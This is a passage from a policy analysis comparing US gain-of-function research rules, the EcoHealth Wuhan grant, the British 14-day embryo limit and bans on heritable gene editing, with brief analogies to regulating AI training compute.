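The government's biosecurity advisers also thought the definition was too narrow. In January 2023 they warned that its emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could lead officials to overlook some research, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. They wanted the definition to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible.

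The record after 2017 supports the critics more than the scientists, although the formal exemptions were a minor part of the problem. Reviewers had almost nothing to review because the definition was narrow and the people responsible for a project decided whether anyone else should examine it.

### The Wuhan grant

The Wuhan experiments also show what can go wrong after an agency approves a project. They were part of the work of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that received nearly $8 million from NIH between 2014 and 2021 and passed some of it to the Wuhan institute, according to The Intercept (2023). In January 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal auditor, published *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

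The auditors found failures at each stage. NIH had not referred the research to HHS for outside review because it judged that the work did not involve the kind of enhanced pathogen the framework covered. It then monitored the grant poorly. EcoHealth told the auditors that the Wuhan institute had not responded to its data requests, according to TheBlaze, so neither NIH nor EcoHealth could check what the laboratory had done.

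NIH had put a numerical limit in the grant. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH immediately. This limit was clear and much easier to apply than the "reasonably anticipated" standard. But only EcoHealth and its partner could tell whether a virus had exceeded it, and the auditors concluded that EcoHealth did not notify NIH immediately. A progress report due in 2019 reached NIH in 2021.

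EcoHealth disputed the charge, and NIH had never specified what "immediately" meant. The HHS Office of Inspector General made 15 recommendations, and the only one still open is that NIH define the process and timeline for immediate notification. A precise limit on what an experiment may produce is of little use if the reporting duty is vague and only the researchers can measure the result. A cap on training compute has the same weakness when the developer owns the chips and keeps the only records.

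HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024) records that HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and proposed to debar it. The missing report had been due more than four years earlier. Debarment cost EcoHealth its main source of money, so a funding rule can punish severely, but debarment could not undo the experiments or produce the missing records.

### From categories to a prohibition

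In May 2024 the White House published a policy that addressed some of these criticisms by dividing research into two categories. The first covered research that used a germ or toxin from a list of dangerous ones and might produce a result from a list of worrying outcomes. Research institutions and their funders oversaw this category. The second covered experiments that might enhance any pathogen enough to cause a pandemic, and these also needed review by a federal department. The policy no longer required a pathogen to be highly virulent, so it covered more research.

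The list of germs was a clear rule that an official could apply, but both categories also depended on what scientists "reasonably anticipated". The scientist made the first assessment and a committee at the same institution checked it. A project would be missed only if both failed to flag it, but both worked for the institution that wanted the grant. An institution that broke the rules could lose funding.

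The 2024 policy was never properly tried, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement within 120 days and, until then, suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a term that covered seven kinds of outcome if they could have significant consequences for society. Whether the consequences were significant was again a matter of judgement. The new pause began much like the one in 2014, with NIH telling grant holders to identify their own affected projects, but scientists who failed to comply now risked losing federal life-science funds for up to five years.

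The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

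This prohibition is entirely a standard. A second tier, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" have one of the same outcomes, and agencies may fund it after an independent review. Experts must therefore distinguish a "substantial risk", which rules a project out, from a "non-trivial likelihood", which only subjects it to review. Under a footnote, if research may help develop medical countermeasures such as vaccines, its potential benefit should be weighed against the harm. The definition of banned research thus includes a weighing of harms and benefits, which is typical of a licensing system.

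ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy combines complex and subjective rules into "a single, clear standard", but two careful reviewers could still classify the same proposal differently. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes the change as a move from a mainly list-based model to a broader, risk-based one. Dropping the list lets the policy cover new organisms. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised gain-of-function work, welcomed this in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no number of lists could cover everything biologists may do.

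Microbiologists again objected to the breadth of the definition. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down these categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy allows work on essential medical products, but a scientist has to convince the reviewers that a project qualifies.

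### Checking what scientists attest

The 2026 policy still begins with self-referral, but it gives scientists stronger reasons to be honest. Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the research falls into either tier. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency looks for dangerous projects that the scientist did not flag. If the agency finds a potential case that it wants to fund, the institution's review committee, which has at least five members, helps write a full risk assessment. A single federal panel then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

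The panel may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audited the full quarter, a scientist who wrongly cleared four proposals would have a

1 − 0.75^4 = 68%

chance of facing at least one audit. But 25% is a maximum, and the policy sets no minimum. NIH alone makes roughly 10,000 new research grants in a typical year, so auditing a quarter of those would mean 2,500 files on top of the panel's ordinary reviews. An auditor who read a file would still be second-guessing a prediction, whereas an inspector who re-runs part of a declared training run can compare two results.

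Penalties give the attestation more force. A scientist or institution that makes a false one can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility. Institutions may also face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. If an approved project unexpectedly turns out to be prohibited, the scientist must stop work and notify the agency within 24 hours, a clearer deadline than NIH's earlier request for a report "immediately".

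Scientists can also lose funding if they fail to recognise and report dangerous research they had not anticipated. Cautious scientists might therefore flag anything doubtful, leaving the panel with too much to review, whereas HHS had too little under the 2017 framework.

None of this has been properly tested yet. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still advising its institutions to monitor agency guidance. Projects that NIH identified as potentially dangerous in 2025 remain on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The second pause has therefore lasted about 18 months. Like the first, it has continued well past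 its planned end because officials had not finished the system meant to replace it.

### Research without federal money

All five sets of rules work through federal funding. This makes them easy to enforce, because an agency can refuse or withdraw a grant without a new law or an inspection. It also means they do not prohibit the research itself. In 2014 the government could only encourage privately funded scientists to join the pause. In 2022 Boston University said it had not been obliged to tell NIH about an experiment with an altered Covid virus, because it had paid for the experiment itself.

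The 2026 policy goes further by requiring any institution that receives federal money for life sciences to check all of its research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and to report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder once a year. The institution may still carry out a dangerous project with a private donor's money, and the policy "strongly" encourages but doesn't require it to have plans for stopping such work. Companies and institutes with no federal funding need not report anything, though ignoring the policy could count against them if they later apply for federal money.

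The government acknowledges this gap in the policy, which says that stopping all such research in the United States would take "additional statutory action", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). A group of officials is to consider what to do about private funding. BioWorld reported that GAO's 2023 audit had also raised the possibility that closing all the gaps in oversight would require legislation.

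Funding rules also stop applying abroad once the funding ends. The new policy prohibits federal support for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which would rule out another grant like EcoHealth's if China is on the list. The United States would then no longer fund risky experiments there, but NIH would also give up its contractual right to ask for the records. That right achieved little in Wuhan, so the loss may be small.

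A ban on federal funding would leave a far larger gap for AI than for gain-of-function research. Private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for nearly all frontier training, so the ban would stop almost none of it. The government could attach conditions to its contracts with AI companies, much as it now requires universities to report their privately funded research, but a company could avoid the conditions by giving up the contracts.

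## The 14-day embryo rule and the bans on heritable gene editing

The American rules on gain-of-function research depend mostly on who pays for an experiment. British embryo law covers every laboratory, whoever pays, and since 1990 it has forbidden scientists to grow a human embryo for more than 14 days. Britain and dozens of other countries also forbid heritable editing, which means starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, whose changes can pass to later generations. No scientist is publicly known to have broken the 14-day rule. But in 2018 one scientist broke a ban on heritable editing, using CRISPR, an editing tool that researchers had introduced only six years earlier.

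### Why the committee chose 14 days

In 1978 an English woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Scientists were soon studying embryos to improve the technique, and according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, no legally binding regulation covered their work. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules.

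Expert bodies proposed different limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. The British Medical Association preferred 14 days, and others preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has embedded itself in the womb. In its 1984 report, the committee accepted that no single limit was correct on biological grounds, but said that a precise decision was necessary to calm public anxiety.

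*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traces the 14-day limit to a meeting on 9 November 1983, when the Warnock committee's 16 members based it on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about 15 days and marks the future axis of the body. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so members could argue that no individual yet existed.

Warnock still wanted the law to set the limit in days. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains that she thought a number would be clearer than a stage of development, and easier to apply consistently and to monitor. Embryos develop at different speeds, and two scientists could disagree about whether a faint line had appeared. But "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for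 human embryo research*. She also denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily.

An American government report had proposed the same limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but it never became American law.

The 14-day limit let people agree on what a laboratory had to do by then, even though they still disagreed about what an embryo is. Three of the Warnock committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and seven opposed creating embryos for research.

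### A strict limit inside a licensing system

A bill to ban embryo research altogether won its first important vote in the House of Commons in 1985, by 238 to 66, but opponents used up the time available for it. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* required licences for it and set an absolute 14-day limit.

Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a specialist regulator, licenses individual research projects if it is satisfied that they need embryos. But under *Activities governed by the Act*, the part of the statute that sets the limit, no licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, counting from the day the process of creating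 the embryo began. The limit therefore comes sooner if an embryo develops unusually fast, but slow development does not extend it.

Time in a freezer does not count toward the 14-day limit. If a clinic freezes an embryo at the end of its fifth day and a laboratory thaws it years later, the laboratory has nine days left. An inspector can check the limit using only the dates of creation, freezing, thawing and destruction, without knowing any embryology.

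The HFEA inspects licensed premises and can suspend or revoke a licence. Under the offences section of the 1990 Act, a scientist who works on embryos without a licence faces up to two years in prison, and one who keeps an embryo past the limit faces up to ten. The HFEA can decide whether to license a project that stays within the limit, but it cannot license one that goes beyond it. An equivalent regime for AI would license training runs below a threshold case by case and ban all runs above it.

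### Twenty-six years without a test

Jane Ellison, then a health minister, said the rule had "held, stood the test of time", as quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*. There is no publicly known prosecution for breaking it. But this is little evidence of how well the rule was enforced in its first 26 years, because no laboratory could have broken it then. Human embryos usually survived in a dish for five or six days, and about nine at most. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022), a discussion paper from the regulator, calls the original limit "in one sense theoretical".

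In 2016 two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York, grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and then destroyed them. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* includes a lawyer's comment that the 14-day limit, previously of little interest, had become a practical question. In a commentary at the time, quoted by The Verge Today, Insoo Hyun and two colleagues wrote that the rule had been effective "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it".

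The two experiments are better evidence of compliance than anything before them, because both teams stopped while their embryos still seemed to be developing. The New York team is the more interesting case because no American statute set a 14-day limit, and its members were following only a professional guideline. They probably had good reasons to follow it, since journals and universities expected them to and a breach could have damaged the whole field.

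The pressure has grown since. In 2023 Chinese scientists reported keeping monkey embryos alive for 25 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics said in June 2026 that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law and no longer because of technical limits.

### The argument over 28 days

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, used to prohibit growing embryos past 14 days. It removed the prohibition in 2021. *Scientists call for review of 14-day embryo research rule*, a blog post from the equipment maker Planer, summarises the change as letting countries relax the limit if the public supported it. The society did not propose a new limit, so scientists not bound by a national law now had to pass a case-by-case review instead of stopping at a fixed number of days.

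The HFEA's proposal for Britain does include a number, 28 days, which would be as easy to count as the current 14. The regulator recommended the extension after a board meeting in November 2024. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, scientists would need permission for each project that went beyond 14 days, and none could go beyond 28. Supporters chose 28 partly because scientists can study later stages in tissue from terminated pregnancies.

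Some people who accept embryo research still oppose the change. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, acknowledged the view that scientists should first learn more from the 14 days already allowed. Warnock warned that opponents of all embryo research would use an attempt to move the limit to attack the whole practice, according to a newspaper article preserved by News Sniffer. She was worried about the agreement behind the rule. If the limit moves from 14 days to 28 once scientists can reach it, people who accepted 14 days as a firm limit may not trust the new one.

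Evidence about public opinion varies with who was asked. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports that most participants in an organised public discussion supported some extension or modification, provided that regulation was strong. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, points to opposition among respondents to the HFEA's consultation. Neither the participants nor the respondents were a random sample of voters, and campaigners can mobilise their supporters to answer a consultation.

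Only Parliament can change the limit, and it has not done so. The Nuffield Council planned to publish a full review in autumn 2026, after a citizens' summit of more than 100 people. In early December the Council was still asking visitors to its *Public dialogue* page to consider possible futures for the rule, and it does not seem to have published the final report.

On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which are too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. A national committee will decide whether each project is justified and proportionate, according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026).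 The law keeps the 14-day limit, although the Dutch government's health advisers recommended 28 days in 2023.

### Embryos made without an egg

The 14-day limit is clear only if everybody knows what an embryo is. Britain's 1990 Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo" and includes eggs undergoing fertilisation or any other process that can result in an embryo. This definition was adequate when every embryo came from an egg.

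Scientists can now grow stem cells into stem cell-based embryo models, which are structures that resemble early embryos. In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made one that resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days in culture. A model has no date of fertilisation and can skip early stages, so an inspector who counted 14 days from the start of culture might let it develop further than the law allows for an embryo.

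British regulators treat these models as outside the Act. Australia has the same 14-day limit, but its law defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop as far as the primitive streak, and its licensing authority decided that some models qualify as embryos. The Nuffield Council says this reading has effectively halted such research there.

In 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, published a voluntary code for British scientists working with embryo models. The International Society for Stem Cell Research tightened its guidance in 2025. The society asks for oversight of all three-dimensional embryo models, and forbids scientists to put one in a womb or grow one until it might survive as a baby. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to state that these models are not embryos, ban their use in reproduction, and set up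 a trial scheme for regulating them. It also worries that models might become able to feel pain, which counting days of growth would not reveal.

Distillation creates the same kind of problem for a compute threshold, because in both cases a new method produces a similar result without meeting the law's criterion. Parliament could redefine "embryo" by what a structure can become, but testing that by letting a human structure develop would be unethical.

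Whether the 14-day rule applies also depends on where the embryo developed. Bristows' *Could research on 16-19 day human embryo provide insight into ban* describes a study of an embryo between 16 and 19 days old that had developed in a woman's body. It fell under the law on human tissue rather than the 14-day rule, so an inspector who found it in a laboratory could not have inferred a breach from its age alone.

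### What the bans on heritable editing forbid

British scientists with a licence may edit an embryo's genes for research and study the embryo for up to 14 days. They may not place it in a woman, because section 3 of the Act allows this only for a "permitted embryo", which excludes one with altered DNA. A breach carries up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as for keeping an embryo past 14 days. The ban is about as clear as the 14-day limit because the forbidden act is a medical procedure that happens on a particular day.

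Parliament has already made one exception. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and a mother can pass on serious diseases through it. Since 2015 British clinics have been able to apply for permission to combine the parents' main DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, and by July 2025 eight babies had been born this way. Girls can pass the donor's mitochondria to their children, so the change is heritable. The government avoided calling it genetic modification by adopting a definition that covered only the DNA in the nucleus.

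Some definitions also cover new methods better than others. The Nuffield Council reports that some scientists expect to be able to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells within about seven years. They could then edit the stem cells instead of the embryo. Britain's existing ban would cover this because a permitted embryo must come from eggs and sperm produced in people's bodies, but a law that forbade only "editing an embryo" might not.

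### How He Jiankui was found out

He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect a cell. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. Doctors could already safely prevent infection from the father by washing his sperm, so the children faced an unknown risk for very little benefit.

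A journalist at MIT Technology Review, rather than an inspector, discovered the experiment in a public register of clinical trials, where He Jiankui's team had entered it in November 2018, after the twins' birth. The journalist published a story on 25 November, and the Associated Press, which He had briefed in advance, followed within hours. He then released videos and presented his work at a conference in Hong Kong. Months earlier, he had told several American scientists about his plans or the pregnancy. Some had advised him not to go ahead, but none had made the information public.

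Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval. They also found that he had arranged for other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules excluded men with HIV from fertility treatment. An inspector would therefore have been checking false documents.

China had banned the use of edited embryos for reproduction in 2003, but only in health ministry rules that carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors instead charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had no medical qualifications and had deliberately broken the rules on research and treatment. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Three years was the maximum for that offence unless prosecutors could show serious harm to a patient. It is unclear what they could have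 charged him with if he had been a licensed doctor.

China closed this gap quickly. Since March 2021 its criminal law has specifically banned implanting edited or cloned human embryos, with up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. The government extended ethics reviews to more institutions in 2023, and in 2024 it issued guidelines that again ruled out clinical use of heritable editing. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and has since proposed further research on editing embryos. The law allows him to do such research as long as he follows the rules and nobody implants the embryos.

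### An application that nobody may receive

The United States has no criminal statute against heritable editing. Congress relies instead on a rider, a condition it has attached to the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2015. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in the spending bill for fiscal year 2027. Under that version, the FDA may not spend money to receive applications to test a drug or biological product in research that creates or modifies an embryo to include a heritable genetic change.

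A company needs such an application before it can test a new product on people. Normally the company may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider the FDA can't receive the application, so the 30 days never start, and a company that went ahead would be running an illegal trial. The rider also prevents officials from considering whether the editing is safe, so good safety evidence can't lead to an approval.

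The rider is very effective at stopping people who apply for approval, but it does nothing to find those who proceed without it. It sets no penalty of its own, and it lapses if Congress leaves it out of a budget. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, before the full committee restored it. The rider also does not cover privately funded laboratory research, so a company can develop its method up to the point of implantation.

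At least two American companies are doing so. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from the laboratory of one, Origin Genomics in New York, where scientists test editing tools on cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, was personally involved with He after his release but says he has no role in the company. She hopes to produce enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the rider. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the other company, Preventive in San Francisco, had considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

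In May 2025, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Preventive announced its funding that October, and Origin began work in March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. The call evidently did not discourage investors, though neither company is known to have started a pregnancy, which is what the moratorium would forbid. Methods are also improving. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University edited early embryos with high precision using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA.

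### Why one rule has been easier to keep

| Rule | Forbidden act | Longest prison term | Publicly known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 14-day limit | Keeping an embryo past 14 days or the primitive streak | 10 years | None |
| British ban on heritable editing | Placing an altered embryo in a woman | 10 years | None |
| Chinese rules before 2021 | Using an edited embryo for reproduction | None specific to editing | Three children |
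| Chinese criminal law since 2021 | Implanting an edited embryo | 7 years | None |
| American rider | Running a trial, since the FDA cannot receive an application | None in the rider | None |

Penalties explain little of the difference. Britain sets the same penalties for both acts, and the American scientists who stopped growing embryos at 13 days would not have faced prison for continuing. He Jiankui risked only three years in prison, but he also seems to have expected praise, so a longer maximum sentence might not have deterred him.

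Outsiders cannot easily detect an embryo grown past 14 days or a heritable edit. An embryo of 15 days is barely visible, and a laboratory can destroy it and change the date in a notebook. But a scientist who grows one gains mainly by publishing the results, which reveals the breach. With heritable editing, the parents want a healthy child and the clinic wants a fee, so neither has to tell anyone. He Jiankui was caught because he wanted to be famous, and a doctor who avoided publicity might not have been. An AI developer is closer to that second doctor, because it can profit from a model without revealing how much compute it used in training.

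Better editing may make breaches harder to prove. He Jiankui's changes to CCR5 did not match the natural variant he was trying to imitate, so a geneticist who sequenced the twins could recognise them as artificial. If a clinic instead corrected a harmful mutation to the usual sequence and made no other changes, the child's DNA could look just like that of a sibling who never inherited the mutation. A test would be conclusive only in rare cases, such as when both parents have two harmful copies and so could not have had an unaffected child naturally.

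The two limits differ most in the demand for what they prohibit. Perhaps a few dozen research groups worldwide would like to study an embryo's third week, and none of them can sell the result to patients. Many more people fear passing on a disease. NPR interviewed Nicole Ezra, who had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition that causes cancer. She and her husband have gone through several rounds of IVF, and lost a pregnancy from the one healthy embryo they obtained. They have invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos for research.

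Most such couples have a legal alternative, because clinics can test IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, each embryo has an even chance of escaping it. With eight embryos, the chance that all of them inherit it is

0.5^8 = 0.4%

Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, therefore says editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people, according to TecnoAndroid. The calculation slightly overstates how well screening works, since many couples never get eight viable embryos. One couple in the same article, who wanted three or four children, got eight from three rounds of IVF, and only three of those were free of the father's mutation.

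Embryo screening, the legal alternative to heritable editing, takes some pressure off the ban, but it may also create demand for editing. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes a woman who paid a company about $10,000 to screen her embryos. She wanted a healthy child, but the company also predicts height and intelligence. Parents who get used to choosing among embryos may want to improve the one they choose, though present methods are far from able to edit a trait that depends on thousands of genes.

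Madsen Pirie argues in the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies* that a national ban would limit editing to people who can afford to travel. A New York fertility doctor has already gone abroad for a procedure that the FDA considers covered by the American rider. In 2016 John Zhang announced the birth of a boy with a donor's mitochondria, from an embryo that his team had created in New York and implanted in Mexico. The FDA wrote to Zhang the following year, when the boy was more than a year old, and told him to stop marketing the technique.
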